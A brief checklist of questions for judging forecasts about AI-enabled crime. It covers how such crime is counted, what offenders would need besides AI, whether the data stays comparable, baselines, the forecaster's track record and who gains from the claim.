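- Does it count every crime that involves AI, or only the harm that AI adds?
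- How would the offender make money, and what besides AI would they need?
- Will the data source still measure the same thing when the forecast comes due?
- Would "no change" or the existing trend have predicted as much?
- Where is the full list of the forecaster's earlier predictions, and who scored it?
- Who gains if people believe it?
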